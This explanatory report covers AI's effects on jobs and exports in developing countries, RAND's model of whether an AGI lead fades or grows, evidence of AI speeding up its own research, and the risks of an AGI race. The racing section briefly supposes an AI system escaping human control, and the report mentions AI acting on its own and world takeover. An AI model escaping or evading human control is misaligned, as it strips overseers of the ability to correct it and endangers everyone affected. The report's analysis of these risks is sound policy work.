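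The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four groups along these lines. The World Bank assumes that AI will tend to automate jobs with high exposure and assist people in jobs with medium exposure. A country's exposure is the share of its workers who have exposed jobs. Each occupation has the same score in every country, so a country with many clerks has higher exposure than one with many farmers.

Exposure can overstate job losses because employers may not adopt the technology and customers may insist on talking to a person. AI can also create new tasks, and cheaper services can attract more customers. In one study cited by the World Bank, an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' output by 15 percent. If the number of enquiries stayed the same, a company would need 13 percent fewer workers, but if lower prices brought in 15 percent more enquiries, it would need just as many.

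Exposure scores can also understate the losses. The ILO's scores date from 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long software tasks. The World Bank compared six exposure measures and found them closely correlated (0.55 to 0.91). But researchers built most of them in similar ways, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### How many jobs are exposed

The ILO estimated in 2025 that about one in four jobs worldwide is exposed to generative AI to some degree, as reported by the development partnership eTrade for all. The share is 34 percent in high-income countries, 25 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 11 percent in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from jobs that AI could automate. Across 135 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues find that the share of jobs in which AI could assist people varies much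 less with national income.

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to the Bank's study that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The study itself estimates 14.2 percent for high-income countries, and the Bank does not explain the difference. The foreword's figure is probably for total exposure, which also includes jobs that AI could assist. The 14.2 percent of jobs that AI could automate and the 18.7 percent it could assist add up to 32.9 percent, and the ILO estimates total exposure at 34 percent. Gill is less likely to have used a different method, because his figure for jobs that AI would enhance in developing economies, one in six, matches the Bank's main estimate.

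In 2024, the IMF economist Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues put exposure at about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. These estimates are higher than the ILO's because the economists counted every occupation that scored above the median as exposed, whereas the ILO's threshold includes only about a quarter of occupations. The World Bank finds that applying the IMF's threshold to the ILO's scores gives similar results.

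Researchers disagree about whether AI will mostly replace people or help them. The World Bank estimates that in developing countries, AI could assist more than three times as many jobs as it could automate. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a study of 122 countries, found more exposure to replacement than to assistance in every country, with replacement making up a larger share in poorer ones. This may be partly because the study also counts work that ordinary rule-based software could do, which accounts for most of the exposure in poorer economies. The study found especially large differences among middle-income countries, so an average for the group may not describe any one of them well.

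Even the ILO's figures may be too high for poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich countries. An office clerk in Warsaw might analyse sales data while one in Dhaka mostly files paper forms, but the ILO gives both the same score.

The gains are less certain than the losses because many of the people AI could help lack adequate internet access. People whose jobs AI could automate usually work online already, even in low-income countries, so employers could replace them fairly quickly. Montes-Rojas and colleagues report that AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of jobs in Latin America, but that only 2 to 5 percent face a serious risk of automation. About 17 million people there could be more productive with AI but lack the necessary digital access.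 Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption sooner than the benefits.

### Job advertisements and young workers

Online job advertisements are among the earliest signs of what employers are doing. The World Bank reviews several studies of these advertisements, and Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study of young workers in the United States.

| Place and period | Comparison | Result |
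|---|---|---|
| 84 economies, 2021–2025 | Advertisements for jobs that AI can more easily replace, before and after ChatGPT's release | Strong fall in high-income countries; small and statistically insignificant effect elsewhere |
| China, 2018–2024 | Online advertisements, before and after generative AI | Fall, especially for entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers |
| South Asia, 2020–2025 | 196,202 firms with different levels of exposure | 1.6% fewer advertisements when exposure rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile |
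| South Asia | The most exposed white-collar occupations in which AI can readily replace people | About 20% fewer advertisements a month |
| United States, late 2022–2025 | Workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations, compared with less exposed peers | About 13% lower employment |

The two South Asian results differ so much because one covers all kinds of firms and the other covers only the occupations most at risk. Together they suggest a large effect on a small part of the labour market. In India, the decline was greatest for entry-level jobs.

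Other causes could explain some of these changes. Interest rates rose sharply in many countries in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The American study controlled for conditions at each firm, so a general slump at technology companies cannot easily explain why young people in exposed jobs did worse than their colleagues. The South Asian results are harder to interpret because hiring slowed most at firms with close ties to foreign businesses. These firms may find it easier to automate work or move it elsewhere, but they would also suffer most from weak demand abroad.

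Job advertisements measure hiring, not employment, and a company can advertise fewer jobs because fewer of its staff are leaving. Advertisements also miss most informal work, so the study of 84 economies is weak evidence that AI has done little harm in poorer countries.

The effects on freelance work are larger, probably because clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large online platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, with the sharpest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. A study cited by Gmyrek and colleagues found that advertisements for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to manual work after ChatGPT's release. Evidence on outsourcing more broadly is mixed. A 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT, found that AI increased outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive. A 2026 study found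 no measurable effect on American trade in services.

AI has also created jobs, but mostly in rich countries. In the first half of 2025, employers in rich countries were over five times as likely as those in middle-income countries to ask for AI skills in job advertisements. Among middle-income countries, such advertisements were most common in India, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40 percent of such jobs in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. Someone who loses a data-entry job would probably need a lot of training to qualify for one of these.

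Few firms in World Bank surveys across six developing countries and the United States expected AI to reduce their own workforce. This is only mildly reassuring, since a firm may expect to grow by taking customers from competitors, and not all firms can do this.

### Indian IT services

India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). This increase is small, at less than 2 percent of the combined staff of just two of them, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and HCLTech. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS grew by just over 4,000 employees in three months, to 598,056 at the end of September, and took on 10,000 new graduates. HCLTech cut its workforce by 3,292, to 223,889, between March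 and June. Its revenue that quarter was 13.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026), though this figure is in rupees, so a weaker rupee also raises it.

The recruitment company Xpheno, by contrast, found that the number of employees at major Indian IT companies fell by 3 percent in 2026, the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that October. Xpheno's figure covers a different period and probably a wider group of companies. By either count, the industry has stopped growing quickly. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the ratings agency Crisil expects weak growth in revenue and staff this financial year and next.

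Revenue is growing slowly too. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that, adjusted for exchange rates, revenue in the quarter to September rose from the previous quarter by 2.3 percent at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) attributes some of the growth to orders from banks and insurers and to sales of AI services. TCS's AI business was bringing in $3.1 billion a year. That figure does not show how much of the revenue is new, because a company may now count as AI work a project it would previously have done without AI.

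AI seems to be affecting prices more clearly than employment. *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that clients of Indian IT firms are demanding steep price cuts and that contracts increasingly pay for results instead of hours worked. Even so, TCS kept an operating margin of 24 percent and Infosys 21 percent. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) attributes these margins partly to productivity gains from AI.

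A company's profit margin can hold steady while its country loses export income and wages. Suppose an Indian company charges an American client $100, of which it pays $60 in wages and $16 in other costs, leaving a margin of 24 percent. AI then lets it do the job with 30 percent less labour, and the client demands a 20 percent discount. The company now charges $80 and pays $42 in wages, $16 in other costs and $3 for AI. Its margin is still about 24 percent, but India earns $20 less from abroad and the company's workers earn $18 less. The company would need 25 percent more business at the new price to bring in as many dollars as before, and 43 percent more to pay as much in wages.

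So far, the largest companies' total revenue has not fallen, so they appear to have found enough new business to offset the discounts. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that South Asian industries with high exposure to AI are attracting more international partners. About 23 percent of formal Indian firms use AI, compared with 43 percent of American ones, so AI's effects on Indian employment may still be at an early stage.

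### Philippine call centres

The Philippines depends more on routine customer service, which AI can do more easily than complex software projects. The World Bank puts employment in Philippine outsourcing at about 1.3 million, but that matches the 2020 figure, so it may be out of date. The industry association, IBPAP, uses a definition that includes IT services and counted about 1.8 million workers in 2024, up from roughly 1.6 million in 2022. By that count, employment was still growing two years after ChatGPT's release.

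That growth is weaker evidence about the years ahead, because the AI tools of 2023 and 2024 mostly suggested answers to a human worker, who still took the call. Voice systems that handle whole calls could remove far more jobs. Cheaper calls may not bring in enough new business to make up for those losses, since a bank's customers, for example, do not call much more often when the bank's costs fall.

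### Whether factories return to rich countries

Robots could also weaken the advantage of low wages in manufacturing. Suppose the labour in a pair of shoes costs $4 in Viet Nam and $16 in Germany, but making them in Germany saves $2 on shipping. The German shoes then cost $10 more. If robots did half the work in both countries, at the same cost in each, the German shoes would still cost $4 more. They would become cheaper only once robots did more than five-sixths of the work. Production can therefore stay where it is under partial automation but could move quickly once automation is almost complete.

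In the late 2010s, the sportswear company Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, but in 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

Studies of ordinary industrial robots suggest that automation in rich countries can either hurt or help the poorer countries that export to them. The economist Marius Faber found in 2020 that robots in American factories had reduced employment in the parts of Mexico whose exports competed with them. Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that when industries in rich countries installed more robots, they bought more from poorer countries, because they produced more and needed more parts and materials. These results are compatible, because a Mexican factory that supplies parts to an automated American plant can gain orders while one that makes the same finished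 product loses them.

Generative AI has so far had little direct effect on factory work. The World Bank finds that countries with many jobs in farming or manufacturing, such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam, have the export industries least exposed to AI. Demand for AI hardware has brought new orders to factories in Mexico, Malaysia and Viet Nam. The World Trade Organization expects AI to make trade cheaper, for example by reducing language barriers and speeding up customs checks. It projects that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040.

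Better robots would change this. In a World Bank scenario of moderate AI progress, AI affects about 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. The share exceeds 50 percent if AI also learns manual work. The second figure is based on an assumption that AI spreads to a tenth of the remaining unexposed occupations each year, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

There is little sign of factories returning to rich countries in large numbers because of AI. But poorer countries could miss out on new factories as well as lose existing ones. If a company builds its next automated plant in Texas instead of Ghana, the loss won't show up in employment figures, because no Ghanaian loses an existing job.

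### Why a small share of jobs can matter

Exposure measures count every job equally, but export jobs also earn foreign currency, which a country can spend on imported fuel or machinery. If an American bank that pays a Manila call centre $20 an hour switches to AI, the Philippines loses $20 in foreign currency for each hour of work. If a Manila shop replaces a clerk with a foreign AI service that costs $5 an hour, the country loses only $5 an hour.

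Industries exposed to AI also tend to be unusually productive. In Kenya, IT, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Per job, they contributed about 11 times as much to growth as the rest of the economy. Across low- and middle-income countries, the most exposed industries also increased their share of employment between 2012 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the increase shows where good jobs were appearing but not how AI has affected them.

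Many of these jobs are a way into the middle class. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave people without elite qualifications a decent salary and helped many women enter paid employment. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that AI could close this route in poorer countries before it is well established, and compare this to premature deindustrialisation. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which export services to their regions, could be especially vulnerable. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25 percent, much of it among graduates.

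The loss of entry-level jobs could take years to show up in total employment. A company that stops hiring graduates keeps its experienced staff, so its headcount falls only as they leave. It may later have too few people ready to replace them, because junior programmers learn by doing the simple work that AI now does.

AI's effect on jobs and exports depends largely on what a country exports. India and the Philippines earn large amounts from office work for foreign clients, and few other industries offer their graduates similar pay. Automating a few percent of jobs there could reduce export earnings and slow the growth of the middle class, even if most workers saw no change in their own jobs. Viet Nam is more exposed to robots that can sew and assemble goods than to the automation of office work. In countries that export mainly metals or farm products, such as Bolivia, AI threatens few existing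 export jobs but could make new service industries harder to develop.

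## Whether a lead in AGI would fade or grow, 2014 to 2026

What middle-income countries could lose from AGI depends partly on how long the leaders stay ahead. If rivals can copy AGI within a few years, several suppliers will compete for customers in Brazil or Indonesia, and late adopters may catch up as Japan and South Korea did with earlier inventions. But if being ahead helps a country pull further ahead, one country could end up producing most of the world's output. Researchers have argued about this since 2014, mostly without equations. In 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a mathematical model of the problem.

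### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. Sceptics answered that technological leads fade. The RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) summarises their reasons: rivals imitate, capital moves to where it earns more, and organisations are slow to exploit what they invent. On this view, if AI improves steadily instead of in one leap, the runner-up should never be far behind. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in 2019, arguing that gradual progress could also produce a decisive advantage.

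Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the world without military force, by growing faster than everyone else until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and leaves aside whether rivals who feared such an outcome would attack first.

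Two economies that both grow by 3 percent a year keep the same ratio for ever. AGI with capable robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. An economy that follows this formula grows at a rate of k times its current output. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and another with 80, and k is 0.0005. The first country initially grows by 5 percent a year and the second by 4 percent. After 10 years their outputs are 200 and 133, so the ratio has risen from 1.25 to 1.5. After 19 years they are 2,000 and 333, a ratio of 6. In year 20 the first country's output becomes infinite, so the formula can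 hold only for a limited time. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow the other 75 percent if the rest of the world traded among themselves. To do that, it would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AGI could raise its share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75, the American share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

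No country makes everything it needs. Without Dutch chipmaking machines, for example, American companies would have to reinvent them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get better terms.

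Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead would grow, since copying is easier than discovering, as East Asia's catch-up growth showed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied American training methods and improved on them. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, helped others build similar systems. Buyers can also take a chip or a robot apart to learn how it works. To prevent such copying, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, and accept a lower national income in the meantime.

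Davidson also expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI might direct workers building robots in a German factory. If several AI companies competed for that job, the factory's owners could keep most of the gain. The same reasoning applies to factories in Mexico or Viet Nam.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would decline once AI did the research, since no person would know the secrets any more. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument deals well with spying, but customers could still study the products the country sold. The country could prevent this by selling nothing abroad, but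 it would lose the income from exports.

Partners may also hesitate to start for political reasons. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome this hesitation. A leader could also make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy.

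Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep others from copying its technology. In his view, the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports. He thinks a single company could also do it, but probably would not.

### The RAND model

Tobias Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a "decisive economic advantage", in which economic feedback makes the lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The second term describes only resources, so a bloc could have such an advantage and never use it to coerce anyone.

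Each bloc produces a single good from capital, human labour and AI. Because the model is about AGI, it treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. Output per person is

y = k^α · [X · (1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, X is the quality of technology, a is the amount of AI labour per person and η is how productive a unit of AI labour is compared with a human worker. The share of income that goes to capital, α, is 0.3. Taking logarithms and subtracting the follower's equation from the leader's gives the gap in income:

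Δy = αΔκ + (1−α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital, Δx the gap in technology and Δz the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy. A logarithmic gap of 0.5 means the leader has about 1.65 times as much as the follower. If all three gaps are 0.5, Δy = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.85, and the leader is about 2.3 times as rich. If the blocs had equal capital, the leader would be only twice as rich. If the leader's investors built enough factories and machines to match its better technology, the capital gap would grow to 1 and the leader would be 2.7 times as rich.

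A fourth gap, Δh, measures hardware such as chips, data centres and energy supply. It limits how much AI a bloc can actually run. Once the initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·(deployment gap that hardware allows)

change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The table explains the other symbols and gives the values for two of Sytsma's illustrative cases, one in which AI progress hits a "scaling wall" and one with a "development flywheel".

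| Symbol | Meaning | Scaling wall | Flywheel | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
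| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

### When a lead fades and when it grows

In these equations, imitation shrinks each gap, but the feedback between use and technology counteracts this. Companies that run AI on a large scale learn how to improve it, and better AI attracts more users.

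Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap stays at 1. The deployment gap then settles where the two terms that drive it cancel out, at ρ ÷ |λz|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ ÷ |λz| a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes |λx|. The lead grows if the addition is larger than the loss, which is the same as

βρ > λx·λz

In the scaling-wall case, βρ is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and λx·λz is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The second product is larger, so imitation erodes the lead, with a half-life of about four years. In the flywheel case, βρ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and λx·λz is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows even though rivals copy the leader's technology fairly quickly. If λx is positive, the leader's technology helps it make better technology, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and the lead grows whatever the values of β and ρ.

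When hardware is scarce, a different loop matters. The leader's higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which let it run more AI and learn more, and this raises its income again. If capital also adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

A hardware shortage can stop a lead from growing. In a third case, which Sytsma calls the "stable gap", all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware this lead would grow, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware it would fade, since 0.01 is less than 0.015, but slowly, with a half-life of roughly 30 years. In the flywheel case the shortage only slows the lead's growth. The logarithmic gap would double about every year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

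Financial obstacles matter less. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot make a growing lead shrink.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

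In about 21 percent of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percent a year faster. By comparison, Pritchett estimated that the gap between the richest and poorest countries in 1990 was about 45-fold. In the remaining 28 percent of runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

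A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but did not affect how many runs converged. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent after a 3-month head start to 62 percent after a 24-month one. With slow investment, it rose from 39 to 58 percent.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology and took about 10 years on average to reach it. In another 80 runs, the loop between income and hardware produced the gap more slowly. Only two runs reached it through the flywheel alone, because a leader whose use of AI grows quickly tends to run short of hardware.

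### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still make a difference once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower makes it harder for the leader to improve its AI, obtain chips and build data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits the leader's sales in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. In the model, each policy changes some of the numbers in the table. For instance, medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04 and cuts β and μ by a fifth.

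| Share of runs that avoided a 100-fold gap | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with self-reinforcing technology | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, without it | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, with self-reinforcing technology | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without it | 10% | 15% | 19% |

In the runs where technology reinforced itself, even strong denial delayed a 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average when it failed to prevent one. Strong denial worked better if the follower began while the leader's advantage was still small, avoiding the gap in about a quarter of these runs. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, and that a government that waits for proof of a growing lead may act too late.

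The results against self-reinforcing technology are poor partly because the policies Sytsma chose have small effects. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. The positive values of λx run from 0 to 0.5, so this makes only about one in eight of them negative. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do much better in the model, though nobody knows whether any real policy could have that effect. The good results in the other runs come from only about 80 simulations.

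Few followers could carry out full-stack denial, because it requires control over part of the chip supply chain, which most middle-income countries other than China lack. In the best-known export controls, the leader restricts the follower instead.

### What the results depend on

The shares in these simulations are not probabilities, because they depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose. The most important input is λx, which was drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Technology is self-reinforcing when λx is positive, so the choice of range alone made it self-reinforcing in about 62.5 percent of the runs. Each of those runs counts as a growing lead, however slowly the lead grows.

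About 2,500 runs must have had a positive λx, and 78 percent of them reached a 100-fold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, where imitation eroded the technology gap, about 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap and 56 percent converged. Readers can combine these figures with their own estimate of how likely technology is to be self-reinforcing. Someone who accepts the rest of the model and puts that chance at 10 percent would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the figure would be about 27 percent.

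The rest of the model also makes leads more likely to grow. Sytsma had no data to estimate β and ρ and so let each vary from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of random pairs in that range have a product above 0.108, the value of λx·λz when imitation is fastest in both technology and deployment. With plentiful hardware, most leads would therefore grow even without an intelligence explosion. Hardware shortages presumably account for much of the convergence in the simulations.

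The lower end of the range for λx has some support in data. Economists commonly assume that knowledge from research loses about 15 percent of its value each year. The upper end rests on a chain of assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year, supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast in the leading country alone, and then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation:

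λx = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

If a tenth of the speed-up survived instead of a quarter, the result would be 0.2. The units also don't match, because the calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap widens in a year, while the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two agree only when that gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good.

When a lead grows in the model, it grows at an accelerating rate. The model measures gaps as logarithms, so each doubling of a gap squares the ratio of incomes, and a leader that was twice as rich becomes 4 times as rich, then 16, then 256. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, some of these gaps would become very large but stop growing. If the model didn't assume that AI can replace people in everything, that would also weaken the feedback while people still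 did much of the work.

For middle-income countries, the biggest limitation is that the model has only two blocs. It leaves out third countries and alliances, and does not model trade explicitly. Brazil could buy AI from both blocs, sell minerals to one of them or join an alliance, and the model covers none of these choices. The follower could also fall far behind while still getting richer. If it grew by 4 percent a year and the leader by 31 percent, after 20 years the follower's income would have more than doubled, but the leader would be about 100 times as rich as the follower. With so large a gap, the follower would almost certainly lose influence.

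### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Since so much depends on λx, evidence that AI helps to build better AI is important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the basic argument. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does a large part of research, total research effort would grow much faster, perhaps fast enough to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. According to the paper, the speed-up would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science gaining more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

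The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

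The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that growth in computing power for training does not explain the speed-up. But outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

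Something other than self-improvement could cause part of the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a role in late 2025. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of AI progress showed a speed-up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while without making the next improvement easier to find.

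Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be helping researchers far more than the doubling suggests. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
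2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the first figure.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about twelvefold. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. If the trend simply continued, AI research would become fully self-improving in less than a year. But the third step is also a reason for caution, because progress would slow again if AI's help stopped growing.

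Even if AI research is now speeding itself up, λx could be negative, because it describes the gap between two blocs. METR compared Anthropic's speed at two times. If Chinese companies' research accelerated as much, Anthropic's progress would not by itself widen the gap between the countries. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic is increasing its lead, because the lower figure could also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its competitors do.

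Faster progress can still widen a gap between countries, because the same delay then leaves the follower further behind in technology, as it did after 1800. If technology improves by 1 logarithmic unit a year and the follower is six months behind, the gap is 0.5. If both countries double their speed, a six-month delay produces a gap of 1, and the follower would have to cut its delay to three months to keep the gap at 0.5. But this would be a single increase, and λx would be positive only if a wider gap made the gap grow faster.

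To find out whether a lead in AGI would fade or grow, researchers would need to track American and Chinese technology over several years, across whole economies and not just on AI tests. So far the two countries are still competing closely. Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American ones in 2025, by Akimitsu's count, although this count does not measure how good the models are.

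## Competition over AGI and the risk of conflict, 2022 to 2026

Nobody knows whether a lead in AGI would fade or grow, but governments may act on a guess. A government that expects a rival's lead to become permanent has reasons to hurry, to suspect the rival's intentions and, in the worst case, to attack. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND warn that a race could cause instability even if nobody builds AGI, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. The other four problems in the paper are weapons that bring sudden dominance, broader shifts in national power, AI that helps amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that act on their own.

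### Racing with less care

Testing an AI system takes time, so a government that fears coming second may cut testing short. Suppose two countries are equally close to AGI. Each values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster, such as an AI system that escapes human control, at −100. If both are careful or both hurry, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one hurries, that country's chance rises to 80 percent. Each hurried project also carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would hit both countries.

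| One country's expected result | Its rival is careful | Its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 8 |
| It hurries | 62 | 21.5 |

Each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and get 21.5 instead of 50. But this depends on how bad leaders think a disaster would be. If they value it at −1,000, a country that hurries alone gets −28, and each country does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

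In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. By comparison, when some American scientists worried before the first atomic test that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

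### Mistaking defence for attack

Countries often arm themselves out of fear, which frightens their neighbours. AI makes this worse because the same system can be used for defence and attack. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's. AI is also harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, because a data centre that runs chatbots looks much like one used to design weapons.

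Official statements can be misread in the same way. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official in Beijing could easily take that as a plan to keep China permanently behind.

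### Striking before a lead becomes permanent

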